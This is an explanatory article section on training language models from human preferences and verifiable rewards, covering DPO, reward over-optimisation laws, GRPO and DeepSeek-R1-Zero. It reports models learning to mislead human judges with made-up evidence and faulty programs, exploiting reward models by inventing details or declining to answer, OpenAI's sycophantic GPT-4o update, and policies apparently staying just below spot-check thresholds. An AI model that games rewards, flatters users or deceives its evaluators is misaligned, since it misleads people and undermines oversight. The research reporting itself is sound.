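People judge more slowly than programs do. For Christiano and colleagues' Atari games, five hours of labour would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of clips, but judging text can take much longer. In a later study, students spent about nine minutes checking each short program. At that rate, checking one program for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would take about 5,000 hours. To save money, OpenAI had most of its comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

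InstructGPT's contractors also disagreed with one another. They agreed on 73% of comparisons, when coin flips would have produced 50%. This limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual contractor only between 73% of the time (if contractors disagree strongly about some pairs) and 84% (if they disagree slightly about every pair). In one experiment, OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had trained on and 70% of those made by others, so much of their apparent error was disagreement between people.

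The Bradley–Terry model turns disagreement into a small difference in score. If 73% of people choose A, the best-fitting difference is 1, whether everyone finds A slightly better or most people love it and a minority hates it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that people's preferences can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. A reward model also reflects the preferences of a particular group of people. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed OpenAI's instructions.

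The most serious limit concerns mistakes that people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests that people tend to write.

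The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The models' correctness barely changed, but people approved of their output more often:

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
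| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

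Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's original code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the code cut them to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

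Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story, switching to a newer base model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

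The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was deliberately not shown the story, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. But Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people, so the figures in the table still describe how those particular models affected human judges, but they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It seems safer to conclude only that a policy can learn to persuade when neither it nor its judge has the information needed to find the right answer. People who judge work beyond their expertise may be in a similar position. Rewarding approval can also encourage flattery, as Lambert notes of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

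### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now use human comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on the same rule for the best policy under a KL penalty, but reverses it. If the best policy multiplies starting probabilities by e^(reward/β), the reward must equal β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, which gives

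P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Training can then adjust the policy directly to predict people's choices. If β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled A's probability and halved B's, the formula gives a 53% chance that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, training increases A's probability relative to B's.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning, but in its basic form it learns only from answers already in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi explain that it therefore needs data covering a much wider range of possible answers than reinforcement learning, which can try new ones. Some developers combine the two approaches by repeatedly generating answers with the current policy, collecting new comparisons and running DPO again. This also addresses the problem that Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong.

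Raheja and Pochhi describe InstructGPT's three-stage process as the basis for aligning GPT-4, Claude and other leading models. But according to Lambert, companies' later training now has many goals beyond alignment, the problem RLHF originally addressed. Sources of reward now include human comparisons, programs that check answers and models that act as judges.

People's choices are also used to test reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several datasets from 2025 used this way. HelpSteer3 covers general chat, science, code and several languages, and determines the preferred response by the majority vote of several people. LitBench uses the number of reader upvotes, and a dataset of writing comparisons uses one person's choice for each pair.

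Some recent methods use a few human judgements to guide a model that does most of the judging. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, two to six people assessed two sample answers for each training prompt. The paper tested two ways of using these assessments. In the first, a model judge saw a prompt's assessments whenever it scored new answers to that prompt. In the second, a reward model was trained on the assessments for all the prompts, then scored new answers without seeing any assessments. In both cases, the judging model compared every pair in a group of new answers on a scale from −2 to +2, and each answer's reward was its average margin over the others.

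## How optimising a learned reward goes wrong

InstructGPT's reward model only estimated what contractors would prefer, and the policy was trained to raise that estimate. When this kind of training continues long enough, the score almost always keeps rising, but the answers improve only for a while and then often get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

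To study over-optimisation, researchers need a measure of quality other than the reward model being optimised. Asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges.

### A large model in place of people

The stand-in, or "gold" model, was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues treated its score as an answer's true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

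They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the policy's parameters, but the chosen answers still come from a different distribution than single answers do. Their KL divergence from the starting policy is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

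It is at most 1.4 when the proxy chooses from 10 answers and at most 5.9 when the proxy chooses from 1,000.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the gold scores were −0.34 and 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a wordy answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the pattern only becomes clear in averages over many prompts.

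### The fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score rises above its starting value by

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

For best-of-n, the gain is αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5. In terms of n:

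| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 answers. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence, so the decline after the peak is slow and best-of-n is fairly safe at the values of n people use.

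Gao and colleagues also tested whether their best-of-n formula could predict new results, because a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves after the fact. They chose the formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β ln d. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 and is back to its starting level at d = 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

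Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much each method has optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

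### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. In the example above, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

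Gao and colleagues tried policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most runs. When they added it, the gold score at any given KL divergence was, surprisingly, the same as without it. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would. A penalty of this kind can keep the gold score from falling after its peak, but it can't make the peak higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

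### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

The simplest explanation for a disappointing proxy is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. The highest-scoring answers will then be partly good and partly lucky. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with an average of zero,

expected quality = proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

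With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. The shortfall grows with the score, but the multiplier is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. Regressional Goodhart alone can therefore make the gains smaller than the proxy predicts but can't make quality fall.

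Quality did fall, so the errors must have been of another kind. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the comparisons, though they didn't test this directly. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may have learned to reward length, and it will keep doing so after extra words stop helping. The first section's example, in which missed errors scored higher than right answers, had the same structure. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which theirs could not.

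Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give examples of such errors in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained one reward model from Qwen3 and another from Llama 3.2, matched so that each predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. Neither model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, while the Llama reward model favoured displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

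Small policies trained against the Qwen and Llama reward models failed in opposite ways. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, the policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100% of cases. Those trained with the Llama reward model did this much less often, but one left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered and the other 98%. So a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to which of its errors a policy will learn to exploit.

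By the end of training, 41 to 66% of the increase in the proxy's score had no matching increase in the gold score, which here is the average of two larger reward models' scores. But the gold score mostly levelled off and never fell by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their KL penalty, which fits the idea of early stopping.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

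DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning law fitted the curve well. With weak KL constraints, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest.

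This seems to happen because comparisons constrain only the answers people compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. DPO's formula depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two, so a policy that gives each of them 50% fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to the third and splits the rest evenly. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many policies that favour unseen answers can fit them. In a small simulation, DPO and related methods did shift probability to answers outside the data.

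### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The theory treats optimisation as picking the best of n random answers. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best answer is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average when n is large. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contains no information about any others, so the gain is limited to about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations, however far the policy moves. The gain is also limited to √(2K) standard deviations, however much data there is, where K is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

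This implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about a quarter. It also suggests that each tenfold increase in data justifies letting the policy's KL divergence grow by about 2.3. A smaller increase would leave some of the data's value unused, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't clearly favour either logarithmic form, but √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The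 experiments used only best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of existing answers, and nobody has yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy in training.

### More accurate judges can train worse policies

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text instead of giving a score, sometimes after reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reasoned first with judges that only named the better of two stories. The gold model was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with it more often on human-written stories. But when each judge was used to train a policy through repeated rounds of DPO on fresh stories, policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight settings, by 126 Elo points on average.

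Making a reasoning judge more accurate didn't always produce a stronger policy. One judge trained a stronger policy when it was 79.2% accurate than a later version of it did at 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, including those several times the size of the policy.

The results suggest that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough to choose a judge for training. They don't establish that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model was itself an answer-only judge that may have shared the other answer-only judges' preferences. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the answer-only policy 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated answer-only policy began with the same line, which the gold model evidently didn't penalise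 much.

### Remedies

Fresh comparisons have some of the best support. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β don't change and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

In the reinforcement-learning example, splitting the journey to d = 2.7 into two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30.

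Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with very small models and a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds and never removed it entirely. The best approach pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original fine-tuned version each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues assumed, worked badly because policies that had already over-optimised seldom recovered.

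Developers can also update the reward model continually. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collected new comparisons after every 64 prompts, choosing pairs of answers about which the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a 9-billion-parameter model matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. With earlier methods of this kind, performance had improved and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so that training raised the probability of winning answers slightly more than it lowered the probability of losing ones. However, one model both simulated the human choices and scored the results, so the experiment couldn't detect errors that this model and the policy shared.

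Spot checks also show promise. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score for a random share of answers during training, and subtracted a penalty when the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They kept the average penalty constant, so rarer checks carried heavier penalties. Checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 points, whereas rare checks with heavy penalties barely helped. Checking suspicious answers was no more efficient than checking random ones, and there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a check. If people did the checking, covering 20% of the answers in one of the main training runs would mean checking about 61,000.

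Evidence for other fixes is weaker. One is to score answers with several reward models, in the hope that they don't share the same errors. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the latest one, although combining them helped more when the models were larger. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, correcting for length changed how models over-optimised but didn't prevent over-optimisation. A KL penalty can also be too strong. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the weakest penalty they tried produced the best stories, presumably because stronger ones kept the policy from reaching its peak.

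### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

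OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included other changes, some of them to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

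This may explain the difference from Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which training barely changed how often policies adopted a user's wrong suggestion. Their reward models gave about the same score whether or not the policy agreed with the user. Thumbs-up ratings probably gave agreement a higher score, so training on them would have favoured it.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. However, the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly repeated what Gao and colleagues call the proxy, the measure that the update had trained the model to improve. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it.

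The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish measurements of how quality changed during training, so it isn't clear whether the model was trained for too long on a reasonable reward or for a normal time on a worse one. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found relevant differences. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the magazine that the behaviour clearly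 contradicted OpenAI's published rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

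## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: improvement from answers a program can check

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with it, and flattery won't affect the score. Training a policy on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in January 2025 to train a base model to solve competition problems well, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining.

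### STaR: keeping the attempts that end well

An earlier, simpler method, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also used known answers in this way. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about 9,700 multiple-choice questions about common sense that came with correct answers but no explanations. Given ten worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the new model to answer all the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

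The final model answered 68.8% of new questions correctly. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning to answer without reasoning.

The loop stalls because a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to the next round. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint for each question it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and deleted the hint before training. This raised accuracy to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 30 times larger. Hints helped even more with addition, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% after one round. They barely helped on school mathematics problems.

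STaR checked only the final answer. On questions with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so some bad reasoning passed the check. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts, the model found more right answers but reached more of them by wrong reasoning. Training on these answers made the model worse.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of two models. R1-Zero, the simpler one, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek skipped instruction fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions, which often leave out checking and reconsidering, would limit what the model tried. DeepSeek prompted the model only to reason first and then give its answer.

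DeepSeek's reasoning problems were of five kinds:

| Problems | Number | How a program checks the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares the final answer with a reference answer |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | Runs the code on hidden tests |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Runs the software's tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compares the answer |

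In mathematics, a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine.

DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computing power. The later R1 model used a learned preference reward for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because DeepSeek found that longer training could lead the model to exploit this reward.

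### Eight attempts at one problem

DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* describes GRPO as simpler than the algorithm used for InstructGPT and says it uses fewer computing resources. By 2026, GRPO had become the standard choice for training with verifiable rewards, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

For each problem, the policy makes a group of attempts. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

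advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two are correct. Ignoring the format reward, the average is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is

√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] ≈ 0.43

Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The update makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely and every token of the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

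| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight than a common one. But the model still learns nothing from a group with no successes, as in STaR without hints.

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it also rewards any false starts in a correct solution. AlphaGo Zero's tree search, by contrast, gave every position its own target. InstructGPT's algorithm usually relies on a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO omits this network, which also saves memory and computation.

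GRPO limits the size of each update and includes a KL penalty. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight at only 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the policy being trained. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's change but didn't keep it close to the base model.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. That comes to 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run.

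### What improved, and what people supplied

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

The answers also grew much longer during training. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek did not directly reward length or reflection. But accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain depended on the higher limit.

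The reward also did not fix some of R1-Zero's problems. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it followed only 46.6% of the prompts correctly on a test of precise instructions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, using edited examples of reasoning, more fine-tuning and a reward for keeping to one language. R1 scored 83.3% on the same instruction test and 79.8% on AIME, although the language reward by itself slightly reduced performance.

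R1-Zero needed no human demonstrations in this stage, but it still relied on work people had done. People wrote most of its pretraining text, which included a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People also wrote most of the problems and reference answers. DeepSeek had a model write tests for some programming problems, then used people's past submissions to keep only the tests that correct programs passed and that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

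Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a pretrained base model. DeepSeek credits pretraining with enabling that model to generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen.

### Does this training add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only strengthens solutions that the base model can already produce, the base model should find them too when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

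1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 95% but lowers it on B to 0%. Averaged over both problems, pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 47.5%. But pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model will probably solve B at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model never will.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models scored higher at small k, but base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from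 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results.

With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would solve about 23% of problems within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems from a school mathematics set and 5 of the 6 from AIME. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

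Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. That goes further than their evidence, because the models in their main experiments had 7 to 32 billion parameters and most had far less training than R1-Zero. Pass@256 is also of little practical use without a judge to pick out the right answer, and a user who asks only once cares about pass@1.

#### Combining skills

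The best counterargument comes from problems with several steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model which gets each step right 30% of the time will complete five independent steps only 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the success rate becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. Improvement on the individual steps can therefore make a hard task solvable, even if the model never practised that task.

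They tested this with calculations in unfamiliar systems, such as a simplified cipher machine. Models trained only on single operations, then attempted chains of two to five. Of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%. Llama and Gemma models also lost some of their earlier single-step skills.

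Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. A model with a 0.24% success rate has only a 27% chance of succeeding within 128 attempts, but a 99% chance within 2,000, so failing 128 times doesn't show that the base model can't solve a problem. For longer chains, though, the difference between rarely and never succeeding stops mattering in practice, because a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need about 29 billion attempts on average to complete 20 steps.

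Other experiments disagree about how readily models combine what they have learned:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to program single features of a physical simulation, such as gravity or a moving box. On some unseen combinations of features, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. It still failed almost completely on motion of a qualitatively new kind.
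- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with unfamiliar structures.

*RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that code is easier because a program can often join two existing parts, while a mathematics problem may need a new plan. Practice on combined tasks seems safer than practice on individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills was not always enough to learn to combine them.

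#### Evidence from 2026

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small model knew for a kind of coded arithmetic. They fine-tuned some copies to work forwards from the start of a problem, some to work backwards from the end, and some to use either method at random. All three groups scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copies with both strategies reached at least 95% because they learned when to use each, while copies with one strategy levelled off at about 50 to 60%. Reinforcement learning also made the model carry out known strategies more accurately, but no new strategy appeared.

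The models' early success rate also matters. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four text operations because correct attempts were rare. Fine-tuning on suitable examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed the same difficulty with help from a teacher model in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across five starting models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then ran three rounds in which the teacher supplied solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, before reinforcement learning continued. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The result shows that the limit can move, but the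 new information came partly from the teacher.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which words training changes. Training raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. In a separate, larger run, the trained model's lead was gone by 256 attempts, when it scored 61.4% and the base model scored 61.6%.

They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35%. The right choice also depended on context. When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" after formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

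The combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be chance. So the trained model had learned more useful choices than its own pass@256 suggests, but its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it learned reasoning the base model could never produce.

Ordinary training with verifiable rewards seems mostly to make small models more reliable at using methods they already have. When a task needs many steps, this added reliability can still produce abilities that are new in practice. These experiments are a weak guide to the largest training runs, which use far more computing power and a much wider range of tasks. A policy can also keep improving beyond what its base model can solve in 256 attempts, if each success brings slightly harder problems within reach.

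### Passing the tests without doing the task

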